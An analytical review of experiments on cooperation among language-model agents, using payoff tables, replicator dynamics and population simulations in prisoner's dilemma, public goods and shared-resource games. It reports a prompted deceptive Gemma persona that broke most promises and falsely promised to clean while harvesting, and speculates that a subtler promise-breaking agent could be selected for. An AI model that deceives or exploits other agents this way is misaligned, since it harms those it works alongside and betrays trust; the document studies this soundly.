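Testing for a stable mix with tournaments takes many games between language models, but a payoff table replaces most of them. Once researchers know what each type earns on average against every other, the replicator equation gives the direction of change from any mix, including mixes no experiment has tested. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces this approach to work on bidding and pricing programs in the early 2000s.

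### From games to rest points

The researchers first choose a few types and have each play several games against every type, including its own. They use the average payoffs as the table A in the replicator equation. Then they look for rest points, where the equation predicts no change. A population of a single type is always a rest point. To find mixed rest points, the researchers take each combination of types and solve for the shares at which those types earn equal payoffs.

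To find out whether small disturbances die out, researchers next calculate the Jacobian, a matrix of how each share's rate of change responds to a small change in any share. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. If all of them are negative, every small disturbance dies out and the rest point is a sink. A sink that contains several types is a stable mix. If all are positive, the rest point is a source, and the population moves away from it after any small disturbance. If the signs differ, it is a saddle, and the population returns after some disturbances but not others, so it eventually leaves.

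The table gives the eigenvalues for a population made up only of type j. A rare type i grows at the rate A_ij − A_jj, which is i's payoff against j minus j's payoff against itself. The population is therefore stable if j's payoff against itself is the largest number in column j.

### Three personas

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube applied this procedure to Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each agent had one of three personas, which its opponent could not see. The neutral persona had no motive beyond its own payoff. The deceptive persona's prompt called it self-interested and allowed it to mislead its opponent. The benevolent persona's prompt told it to care about the opponent's payoff as much as its own, to avoid deception, and to defend its score against exploitation.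 Every game lasted 30 rounds, and each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. Each of the six pairings played 15 games in which each agent could send the other one sentence per round, and 15 games without messages.

The table gives the average payoff per round to the persona in each row. For comparison, at this rate of accidents, two constant cooperators each earn 2.89 and two constant defectors each earn 1.29.

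| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The three populations with a single persona are the corners of the space of possible mixes:

- **All neutral:** residents earn 2.33. A rare deceptive agent earns 1.69 and dies out, but a rare benevolent agent earns 2.34 and can invade. The corner is a saddle, and it misses being stable by 0.01.
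- **All deceptive:** residents earn 1.45, while a rare neutral agent earns 1.55 and a rare benevolent one 1.68. Both can invade, so the corner is a source.
- **All benevolent:** residents earn 1.90, and rare neutral and deceptive agents earn 1.84 and 1.63. Neither can invade, so the corner is a sink.

The benevolent persona has the highest payoff in every column, so it earns more than the others in any mix, and the dynamics have no mixed rest points. If the three personas start with equal shares, benevolent agents earn 1.97, neutral agents 1.91 and deceptive agents 1.59, against a population average of 1.82. The benevolent and neutral shares grow while the deceptive share shrinks, and benevolent agents then slowly replace the neutral ones.

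The paper doesn't specify whether the agents in the table could send messages, but they almost certainly could. Only the benevolent corner is stable in the table, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues report as typical of games with messages. Without messages, the neutral corner was usually the stable one.

The paper describes this as a flow towards benevolent cooperators, but the payoffs suggest that benevolent agents cooperated less than neutral ones. When the two meet, the benevolent agent earns 2.34 and the neutral one 1.84. A lone defection puts a player 5 points ahead, so this gap of 0.50 means that the benevolent agent cooperated about 10 percentage points less often. Across its games with messages, the benevolent persona tried to cooperate in only 33 percent of rounds. The instruction to defend its score may explain this, since every accidental defection can look like an attempt at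 exploitation. Its play most resembled a harsher version of tit for tat.

The payoffs between these two personas are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with the benevolent agent as the defector. A benevolent agent earns 2.34 against a neutral agent, which earns 1.84. Two neutral agents earn 2.33 each, and two benevolent agents earn 1.90 each. If benevolent agents replaced a neutral population, the average payoff would fall by almost a fifth.

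Deceptive agents, however, hardly exploit anyone. They earn slightly less than their benevolent opponents and only 0.14 more than their neutral ones. They lose because the other types do much better among themselves, as was the case with the aggressive strategies of Willis and colleagues.

In a nearly all-neutral population, the share of deceptive agents would shrink at a rate of 0.64, while the share of benevolent agents would grow at only 0.01. Such a population could soon lose its deceptive agents and then look for a long time like a stable mix of neutral and benevolent ones, although according to the table only one type will eventually remain.

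### How certain the outcome is

A margin of 0.01 per round is 4.5 points over the 450 rounds each pairing played. Two accidental defections by neutral agents could have erased it, since each can lower the benevolent partner's score by 3 points. Rounding also matters, because the margin between the unrounded payoffs could be anything from 0 to 0.02.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured the effect of such luck with a bootstrap. For each pairing, they drew 15 games at random from the 15 played, allowing repeats, then rebuilt the table and found its rest points again. They did this 2,000 times. Without messages, the neutral corner was stable in 86 percent of the resampled tables and the deceptive corner in 26 percent. These figures total 112 percent, so both corners were stable in at least 12 percent of the tables. With messages, the benevolent corner was stable in 70 percent of the tables,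 and deceptive agents died out.

Rest points with all three personas present appeared in 4.6 percent of the payoff tables without messages and in 0.05 percent, or one table in 2,000, with messages. All were saddles, so none was a stable mix. The percentages reflect uncertainty about the payoffs and are not shares of a population.

Whether neutral or benevolent agents prevail is less certain than the figure of 70 percent suggests. Benevolent residents earn 0.27 more than a deceptive newcomer but only 0.06 more than a neutral one, so in most of the tables where the benevolent corner was unstable, neutral agents must have been able to invade. A standard error of about 0.11 on the 0.06 margin would let them invade in 30 percent of tables. If the 0.01 margin is equally uncertain, the neutral corner would be stable in about 46 percent of tables. If the two margins also vary independently, each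 persona could invade the other in about 16 percent, producing a stable mix of neutral and benevolent agents. This rough calculation shows that luck in a few games can determine whether a stable mix appears. The disappearance of deceptive agents is much more certain, because the margins against them are several times larger than the error.

### How messages repair cooperation

Two games between neutral agents illustrate the difference messages make. In the game without messages, the agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then copied the other's last move, but out of step, so one went back to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In the game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from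 then on. Both cooperated in round 18, and cooperation mostly held for the rest of the game.

After a round of mutual defection, both agents have to return to cooperation at the same time, because an agent that cooperates alone gets nothing. A neutral agent returned with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If the two agents decided independently, both would return at once less than 1 percent of the time without messages and about 5 percent of the time with them. An announcement can raise the chance further by telling each agent when the other will try. Zagorsky and colleagues also found that when moves can go wrong, a cooperative strategy must recover quickly while still limiting exploitation by defectors.

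An announcement helps only if the partner has reason to believe it. Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1 percent of theirs, and deceptive agents broke 84 percent. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about half a bit of information about the sender's next move, while those from deceptive agents carried almost none (0.02 bits). Any agent can promise to cooperate, but in a two-player game the partner soon sees whether the sender keeps its promises and can stop cooperating if it doesn't. In a four-player game where cooperators could not exclude an individual agent from the benefit, messages helped the deceptive agent instead.

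Research on people suggests that messages between players will not increase cooperation in every repeated game. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let participants announce their intended moves in a repeated game with errors. Most messages were honest, and they increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but reduced it when the returns were lower. Gemma's agents played with only one set of payoffs, so their results do not show how high the returns must be for messages to increase cooperation among language models.

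*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that in evolutionary models, forgiveness after an apology restores cooperation only if apologizing lowers the offender's payoff enough. Apologies worked for Gemma without such a penalty, partly because no persona was designed to abuse them only occasionally. An agent that kept most of its promises and passed off a rare deliberate defection as an accident would be harder to detect than one that broke 84 percent of them, and selection might favour it if it could arise.

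The prompt may also have made repair harder. According to the prompt, the game had a 70 percent chance of continuing after each round, which implies an average of just over three rounds, but every game lasted 30. An agent that believed the prompt would have expected little benefit from future cooperation. An accurate description might have led to more cooperation in both conditions and a different table.

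### Programs that read each other's code

A program that the other player can read before the game shows how it will act, whereas a message can be a lie. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program. For example, suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a single prisoner's dilemma, both earn 3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and earn at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even without repetition.

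Letting programs read each other's code adds cooperative equilibria but doesn't remove mutual defection as an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game remains one when players submit programs that ignore their input and always make the same move. If the opponent's program always defects, defecting is still the best reply, even for a player who can read its code.

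This fits the bistability that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found among Kimi K2's programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. In their calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were stable, but a population of pure payoff maximisers was not.

Reading code probably did not sustain the cooperative population, though. In a related experiment, pairs of agents played ten matches, writing a new program for each after seeing the opponent's previous one. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves. The models themselves kept reacting to the code they read, and only 9.9 percent of strategies in later matches showed no link to the opponent's previous program. So the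 adaptation happened mainly between matches, when the models rewrote their programs.

Human programmers have had similar difficulties. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, analyzing an opponent's code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. But the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which would also cooperate after mutual cooperation, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the programs recognised similar code.

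The outcome was different in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid where red and blue coins appear, and each player has one colour. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour. From every mix of the three objectives, the replicator equation led to a population of pure payoff maximisers, with no cooperative or deceptive agents left.

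Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. All three types earned most against cooperative opponents, so the payoff maximisers would earn less as they took over. In the worst case, two players who each took the nearest coin would gain nothing on average, since taking a coin of one's own colour adds 1 point to the pair's total and taking one of the other colour subtracts 1.

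Neither game produced a stable mix. But the paper shows the dynamics only as a flow diagram, without a numerical payoff table or resampling, so the payoff differences behind its stable populations could be large or as small as the 0.01 in Gemma's table.

### Sampling error

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) shows that if every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, no player in the true game can gain more than 2ε by leaving an equilibrium of the estimated table. The estimate may understate the payoff from switching by up to ε and overstate the payoff from staying by up to ε, and the two errors add up.

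They also calculated how many games this takes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each of K table entries is an average over n independent games, then all the estimates are within ε with probability at least

(1 − 2e^(−2ε²n))^K.

For one poker example, Tuyls and colleagues had 100 samples per entry and would have needed about 886,000 to be 95 percent sure that every payoff was within 0.05 of its true value, on a scale from −13 to 13. For Gemma's nine entries, on a scale from 0 to 5, errors below 0.005 would be small enough to confirm a margin of 0.01. The formula requires about three million games per pairing for that precision, in the worst case where payoffs vary as widely as possible. With the standard error of 0.11 estimated above, the margin would be twice its standard error after around 8,000 games per pairing, compared with the 15 that Tirapongprasert and colleagues had.

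The guarantee also doesn't determine where the population will go, since it only limits how much a player can gain by switching. Under the replicator equation, the direction depends on which type earns more, however small the difference. In Gemma's table, an all-neutral population is almost an equilibrium because no agent can gain more than 0.01 by switching, yet the equation predicts that benevolent agents will eventually replace the neutral ones. Users would hardly notice such a small difference between two assistants, and in a small population chance would often outweigh it.

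An analysis based on too few games can find equilibria that don't exist. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and looked for approximate equilibria in them. With 100 samples for each combination of strategies, they found many false equilibria, which steadily disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000. They also report that bootstrapping often gives a well-calibrated estimate of how far a calculated equilibrium is from a true one. Resampling Gemma's games is therefore a good way to check how much the results depend on chance within those games, but it cannot show what would have happened with another model or with differently worded personas.

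### Missing types and agents that adapt

The dynamics can only include types that the researchers put into the table. In both studies a prompt imposes each type, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues say the natural next step is to let personas emerge through selection. Adding one type can change the prediction. In an example from Tuyls and colleagues, one version of the Go program AlphaGo beat another, so the stronger version would take over a population of only these two. When they added Zen, an older program that beat the stronger version but lost to the weaker one, the calculated population cycled around a mix of all three.

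One remedy is to search for a new strategy that does well against the predicted population, add it to the table and repeat the calculation. Wellman and colleagues describe several such methods, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest one of them for future work. For Gemma, researchers might search for an agent that exploits the benevolent persona's record of keeping its promises.

A fixed table also assumes that a type plays the same way whatever the rest of the population does. Gemma's agents knew only the history of their current game. But suppose neutral agents could learn that most of their partners were benevolent, and began to play against them exactly as benevolent agents do. They would earn 1.90 instead of 1.84, and the disadvantage that was supposed to eliminate them would disappear. The table's entries would depend on the population's makeup, so the rest points calculated from the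 original table would be unreliable.

Models may also respond to features of the game that don't alter the path predicted by the replicator equation. Doubling every payoff, for example, only makes the predicted population move along the same path twice as fast. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared language models with a simulation of imitation in a finite population, where higher stakes strengthen selection. Higher stakes favoured constant defection in the simulation, but the models' behaviour changed in the opposite direction. The paper notes that the simulation describes selection among fixed rules, while the language models it tested were not subject to selection. A payoff table measured at one level of stakes may therefore be wrong at another, even for the same models and prompts. Researchers would have to measure the payoffs again whenever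 the stakes or the mix changed substantially, and the method would lose much of its advantage over running the population directly.

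## Groups of many agents: imitation, mutation and free riding

A payoff table for pairs assumes that an exploited agent can stop cooperating with the opponent that exploits it. When many agents share a service, an agent can't single out the exploiter, because if it stops limiting its own use, it slows the service for everyone, including those still limiting theirs. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives this as the reason two people can keep cooperating by reciprocating, while cooperation among three or more declines over time.

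### Reciprocity with more than two players

Suppose the four-player public goods game, in which each contribution returns half a unit to every player, lasts 20 rounds. A strict reciprocator contributes in the first round, and after that only if everybody contributed in the previous round. Four strict reciprocators earn 40 units each. If a constant free rider replaces one of them, contributions stop after the first round, and the free rider ends with 21.5 units and the reciprocators with 20.5 each. A reciprocator therefore earns more than a free rider would in its place only when the other three players are all reciprocators. When groups form at random, reciprocators earn more than free riders on average if they make up more than 30 percent of the population. In groups of 64, with contributions still doubled and shared equally, that threshold rises to 95 percent.

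A more lenient reciprocator could keep contributing alongside a few free riders, but then each free rider earns more than the contributors. With several opponents, it is also unclear whose behavior to reciprocate, one of the difficulties that *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* addresses. In the simulations of *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, reciprocal strategies in small groups performed much as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, but their success depended critically on group size.

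People can get around the problem if they also deal with each other privately. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round every participant also played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the public good, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected on them. Defecting on a neighbour penalised only that person, but it required participants to know which neighbours had contributed.

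### Three games among 512 users

In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, the agents are programs that do not play a second game. After each round, a program receives the number of others that cooperated but not their identities. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs for each of two attitudes in each of three games, 9,216 in total. The prompts used four words for the Collective attitude (altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial) and four for the Selfish one (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish).

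Groups have n members, and n_c of them cooperate in a given round. The table shows what each member earns in that round.

| Game | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 2n_c/n | 2n_c/n + 1 |
| Collective risk | 2 if n_c ≥ n/2, otherwise 0 | 3 if n_c ≥ n/2, otherwise 1 |
| Common pool | S/(2n) | S/n |

In the common pool game, n members share a resource such as fish, whose stock S starts at its maximum of 4n. If n_c members cooperate in a round, a fraction n_c/(2n) of the stock survives the harvest. The surviving stock R then grows to R + 2R(1 − R/4n), up to the maximum. If everybody cooperates, half the stock survives and grows back completely, so each member earns 2 in every round. If everybody defects, each earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

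Each simulation starts with 512 users spread evenly over the six combinations of model and attitude. In every generation, each user's assistant plays four games in randomly formed groups. A user then compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale where the range of possible payoffs has length 1. This is called the Fermi rule, after a formula of the same shape in physics. The number β is the strength of selection. When β is zero, users copy at random half of the time. When β is very large, they copy whenever the peer earned more and never when the peer earned less.

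Willis and colleagues use β = 1 in their main simulations. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* calls that value consistent with experiments on people, but its meaning depends on the unit of payoff. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, a peer who is ahead by a tenth of the payoff range has a 52 percent chance of being copied, so users pay little attention to payoffs. Huynh and colleagues also set β to 1 in the game with the risk of catastrophe, but the endowment there is 40 units, and a lead of a tenth of it (4 units) leads to copying 98 percent of the time.

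In each generation, a user's model and attitude each have a 0.25 percent chance of changing at random. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
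| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Every contribution to the public good raises the group's total by the same amount, so welfare of 65 percent means that agents contributed in 65 percent of their moves. Only 40 percent of the agents had the Collective attitude, so even if they always contributed, the Selfish agents must have contributed in at least 42 percent of their own moves. In groups of 64, by contrast, agents contributed in only 4 percent of all moves, so even the Collective agents must have been free riding most of the time.

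In the collective-risk game, the agents in groups of 64 reached 23 percent welfare, slightly below the 24 percent they would have scored if none of them had ever contributed. The lowest possible total occurs when 31 members contribute, one short of the threshold.

Larger groups also changed the incentives. Because the pot always doubles, each contribution returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* reports that studies of people have found negative, positive and unclear effects of group size, and that researchers who expect a negative effect assume that the benefits shrink as groups grow. In the collective-risk game, the threshold grows with the group, but a single contribution is less likely to decide the outcome. In the one-shot version, that probability peaks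 at 44 percent for groups of four and about 10 percent for groups of 64. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* uses such probabilities to explain why keeping the threshold fixed while the group grows would not help either. The results for 64 agents apply to services where the benefit of one user's restraint is spread thinly over everyone else. City St George's reports that language model groups can also behave in qualitatively different ways at different sizes in a pure coordination task, where nobody can free ride.

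### Payoffs or mutation

As the small standard error of the 40 percent share suggested, the attitudes coexist within runs. When Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations of all three games with more games per generation and with weaker and stronger selection, no standard error for the Collective share exceeded two points. To see whether mutation could be responsible, let x be the share of Collective users and δ the amount by which Selfish users earn more, as a fraction of the payoff range. Copying changes x only when users with different attitudes compare payoffs. Collective users switch to Selfish at a rate of x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(−βδ)), and Selfish users switch to Collective at a rate of x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(βδ)). The difference between the two is the loss of Collective users in each generation, and mutation at rate u has to make up for it:

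x(1 − x) tanh(βδ/2) = u(1 − 2x).

*Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) uses the same kind of balance to show that mutation, or "exploration", lets cooperators and defectors coexist in a game that defectors would otherwise win. The more often agents explore, the closer the resting point moves to an even split.

With u = 0.0025 and β = 1, mutation holds the Collective share at 40 percent if Selfish users earn 0.4 percent of the payoff range more than Collective users, which is less than 0.01 units per round in the four-player public goods game. It holds the share at 11 percent if the gap is 4 percent of the range. Both gaps are half as large if a random change of attitude can also return the old attitude. Mutation is therefore strong enough to maintain these mixes, provided that the two attitudes earn almost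 the same.

The simulations with other values of β can test the equation. If the payoff gap stays the same, the equation predicts how the share of Collective users changes when users give payoffs more or less weight. The predictions below start from the share at β = 1 and do not depend on the exact mutation rate. All figures are percentages of Collective users.

| Game and group size | β = 0.25, predicted | β = 0.25, simulated | β = 4, predicted | β = 4, simulated |
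|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good, 64 | 29 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Common pool, 64 | 38 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Public good, 4 | 47 | 53 | 22 | 18 |
| Collective risk, 4 | 37 | 26 | 5 | 24 |
| Common pool, 4 | 52 | 61 | 70 | 12 |

In groups of 64, the predictions are close in all three games. Collective agents earn less, but they persist because mutation keeps producing them. They would probably disappear if users stopped experimenting.

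The public good in groups of four follows roughly the same pattern, except that with β = 0.25 the Collective share settles slightly above one half, which means that Collective agents earned a little more than Selfish ones. The two attitudes have such similar earnings in this game that modest changes in the population can reverse which one earns more.

In the collective-risk game with groups of four, payoffs are a likelier explanation for the stable mix than mutation. Making selection sixteen times stronger hardly changes the Collective share, which would have fallen to about 5 percent if it depended on mutation. Stronger selection also raised GPT-5.4 Mini from 31 to 77 percent of the population, and if its two attitudes earned almost the same, mutation could still maintain a large Collective minority. But the final shares should then have varied by about 12 percentage points between runs,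 assuming each user compares payoffs once per generation. They varied by less than 5 points, since the published standard error rounds to zero.

The one-shot threshold calculation with a benefit of 2 gives no mix of agents that always contribute and agents that never do, so the mix must come from programs that respond to what others do. One possible explanation is that further contributions are wasted once half of the group contributes, so an additional Collective agent helps most where there are few others like it.

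The attitude labels can be misleading in the common pool game with groups of four. Strong selection (β = 4) removes most Collective agents, leaving Gemini's Selfish programs at 87 percent of the population and its Collective programs at 11 percent. Yet the population cooperates almost all the time, and welfare is 94 percent, higher than with weaker selection. Willis and colleagues attribute this to Gemini, which does well in small groups even when nearly everyone is Selfish. Its Selfish programs cooperate in the first round much more often than those of the other models, and in this game a single round of general defection destroys the stock.

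The payoffs of the common pool game could also sustain a stable mix of cooperators and exploiters. Suppose each agent in a group of four makes the same move for all 20 rounds. If the other three cooperate, an agent earns 46 by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If one of the other three defects, the agent earns only 12 by defecting and 23 by cooperating, because two constant defectors exhaust the stock. When groups are random, these payoffs give a stable mix of about 84 percent cooperators, provided that cooperators start above 14 percent.

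The way users copy also matters. In the first version of the study, the 64 most successful agents stayed unchanged and the others copied agents in proportion to payoff, with a 10 percent mutation rate. A run ended when one combination of model and attitude made up 75 percent of the population, or after 200 generations. For the public good, Claude Haiku 4.5 with an "Exploitative" attitude was the most common combination at the end of all 100 runs at both group sizes. It reached 75 percent after an average of 14 generations in groups of 64, but never did in groups of four. Stopping runs at 75 percent and reporting the most common combination cannot show whether the rest of the population would have lasted.

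Experimentation by users does not always protect cooperators. Pinheiro and colleagues also simulated 1,000 agents on a network in which a few have many neighbours. Without exploration, such a network can help cooperators by letting them form clusters. When selection was strong and exploration exceeded a critical rate, the population behaved as if there were no network. The researchers then let exploration fall gradually from constant random change to almost none, much as users might experiment less after finding an assistant they like. Cooperation ended lower than it would have without exploration, and under strong selection it vanished.

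### Do cooperative groups spread their members' strategies?

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. When groups are small, some will by chance consist entirely of Collective agents. These groups do much better than others, so many users copy their members.

This argument fails for agents that always contribute or always free ride. When groups of four form at random from a large population with 40 percent contributors, free riders and contributors have the same 6.4 percent chance that all three of their partners contribute. Free riding earns half a unit more than contributing whatever the partners do, so the high payoffs in all-contributor groups do not reduce the free riders' average advantage. This advantage is a quarter of the payoff range. According to the balance equation, mutation would then maintain only about 2 percent contributors, far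 fewer than the 40 percent with the Collective attitude.

Group selection requires either that cooperators meet more often than they would by chance or that partners respond to an agent's behaviour. The agents in these simulations meet at random, so group selection must depend mostly on how the programs respond. Two of the programs that Willis and colleagues publish as the most typical of their kind respond to how many of the group contributed in the previous round. GPT-5.4 Mini's typical Collective program for the public goods game contributes in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the group contributed in the round before. Gemini's typical Selfish program defects in the first and last rounds. In between, if at least half of the group contributed in the previous round, it starts contributing with a probability equal to the share of contributors. Once it has started, it continues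 as long as at least half of the group contributes.

Two GPT agents can get this cooperation going in a group of four, and soon all four members contribute. With one GPT agent and three Gemini agents, everybody defects from the second round on. A GPT agent with exactly one other GPT agent in its group therefore earns about 37 over 20 rounds, while a Gemini agent in its place would earn 20.5. If two or three of the others are GPT agents, cooperation starts whichever program the remaining member is, and a Gemini agent earns about 1.2 more than a GPT agent would because it skips a few contributions. Each program earns more than the other when the other is common, except that GPT agents cannot spread from below about 1 percent of the population. Payoffs alone would keep the two in a stable mix with about 84 percent GPT agents.

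The Selfish program in that mix is only a mild exploiter, since it contributes most of the time. A constant free rider would completely displace the same GPT program, because the GPT program keeps contributing even alongside two free riders that each earn twice as much. With 512 programs for every model and attitude, the population contains many such pairings, and their average is apparently close to even.

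Small groups help cooperation here because their composition varies more. In a population with 40 percent Collective agents, 52 percent of random groups of four have at least half Collective members, but only about 7 percent of groups of 64 do. Programs that wait for half the group to contribute will therefore often start cooperating in small groups but rarely in large ones. A version of the group-selection argument works here, but it relies on conditional programs rather than on groups that happen to contain many unconditional contributors.

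One of the repeated simulations supports this reading. Each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, which made it much less likely to meet only Collective partners. The Collective shares in groups of four were still almost unchanged, at 40, 19 and 54 percent, so Collective agents don't need a run of lucky groups to stay in the population.

Selection can also act on groups directly. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, Zhang and Perc (2016) simulated groups that sometimes came into conflict, and whose members also competed with each other. The strategy that eventually prevailed contributed fully when others did but could not be exploited within its group, so groups that used it outperformed the rest.

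Selection within a single group can reward an agent for harming the group, as in the experiments of Huynh and colleagues. Selection there favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Suppose it does this alongside five agents that contribute 2 units every round. The pool ends at 118, just short of the target of 120. If the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, Qwen keeps 2.2 units on average and the others keep 2 each. If Qwen had also contributed 2 units in the last round, every agent would have kept 20. Qwen still has the highest payoff in its group. At this level of risk, groups of models chosen by such selection reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models chosen at random.

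At moderate and high risk, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the fair contributor that won in larger populations, also won with as few as seven or eight agents. But Huynh and colleagues found that the winner could change under weak selection or when they removed one of the five models, so larger populations may not always select fair contributors.

Users could avoid copying agents like Qwen by looking at how well whole groups do. *When groups attract* (2026) reports that, among the ways of imitating success studied in earlier theory, copying based only on group success favours cooperation most. Huynh and colleagues cite a similar result for language models from *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. On a shared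 service, however, users can more easily see how quickly their own jobs finish than judge how well a group of agents works together. They also have little reason to prefer an assistant that helps everyone else as much as it helps them.

### A deceptive agent among cooperators

Programs written in advance cannot talk to one another, so the simulations don't show whether messages would help larger groups. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* tested this with four Gemma agents that shared a supply of apples for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent either harvests or cleans. Harvesters divide the available apples equally, and cleaners get nothing. Waste grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners can hold it steady. Once waste exceeds 15 units, the apple supply shrinks, and at 100 units there are no apples left.

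The table shows average payoffs per round for groups in which one agent had a different persona from the other three.

| Group | With messages: lone agent | With messages: each of the others | Without messages: lone agent | Without messages: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
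| One benevolent, three deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

When agents could send messages, a deceptive agent among benevolent ones earned nearly twice as much, and each of the others earned about a third less. The deceptive agent falsely promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The benevolent agents cleaned in 71 to 78 percent of rounds with messages, compared with about 62 percent without them, which kept the supply high for the deceptive agent.

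As in the two-player game, the agents could tell who had broken a promise, because they saw who had harvested in each round. But if they had stopped cleaning in response, they would have ruined the supply for themselves as well as the free rider. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that a public message is not addressed to anyone in particular, so no single agent is responsible for challenging a false one.

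To spread, the deceptive type must earn more than benevolent agents across the population, not just those in its own group. In a large population with few deceptive agents, most benevolent agents would be in groups of their own kind. The highest total in any of the groups with one odd member was 11.5 per round, or 2.9 each if divided equally. The lone deceptive agent earned far more, at 7.13, so its type could almost certainly invade.

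A stable mix also requires that benevolent agents can spread when they are rare. With messages, a lone benevolent agent earns 0.79, so agents in a group of four deceptive ones would have to earn less than that each. If they never cleaned, waste would reach its maximum in the thirteenth round and they would average roughly 0.7 each over the whole game, which would make a mix just possible. But deceptive agents do sometimes clean. With messages, a group of one neutral and three deceptive agents earned 11.25 in total, which is hardly possible if only the neutral agent cleans, since it can remove only half of the new waste. If deceptive agents also clean when they are among themselves, they probably earn well over 0.79, and benevolent agents could not return. Benevolent agents could return more easily without messages, because a lone one then earns 1.86. In this game, messages therefore help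 exploiters enter a cooperative population and make it harder for cooperators to re-enter an exploitative one.

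## Whether cooperative norms last over generations of agents

When four agents share a supply of apples, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a free rider hurts its whole group. In the donor game, each donor decides whether to help one recipient, so it can refuse an exploiter without harming anyone else. Cooperation through reputation, in which agents help those who are known to help, is called indirect reciprocity. It could sustain cooperation among thousands of assistants that rarely deal with the same partner twice, but only if they share a norm, a rule about whom to help and which acts earn a good reputation.

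### Why refusing help must sometimes count as good

The simplest such norm is image scoring. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help recipients whose scores are high enough. Let b be what the recipient gains from help and c what the donor gives up. Vallinder and Hughes give qb > c as the condition for image scoring to keep out free riders, where q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. If b is 2 and c is 1, donors must know the score more than half of the time.

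Under image scoring, as under tit for tat, indiscriminate helpers can become common by chance, which allows free riders to return. Okada (2020) notes in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* that an image scorer also lowers its own score by refusing to help a free rider, while an indiscriminate helper keeps a perfect score.

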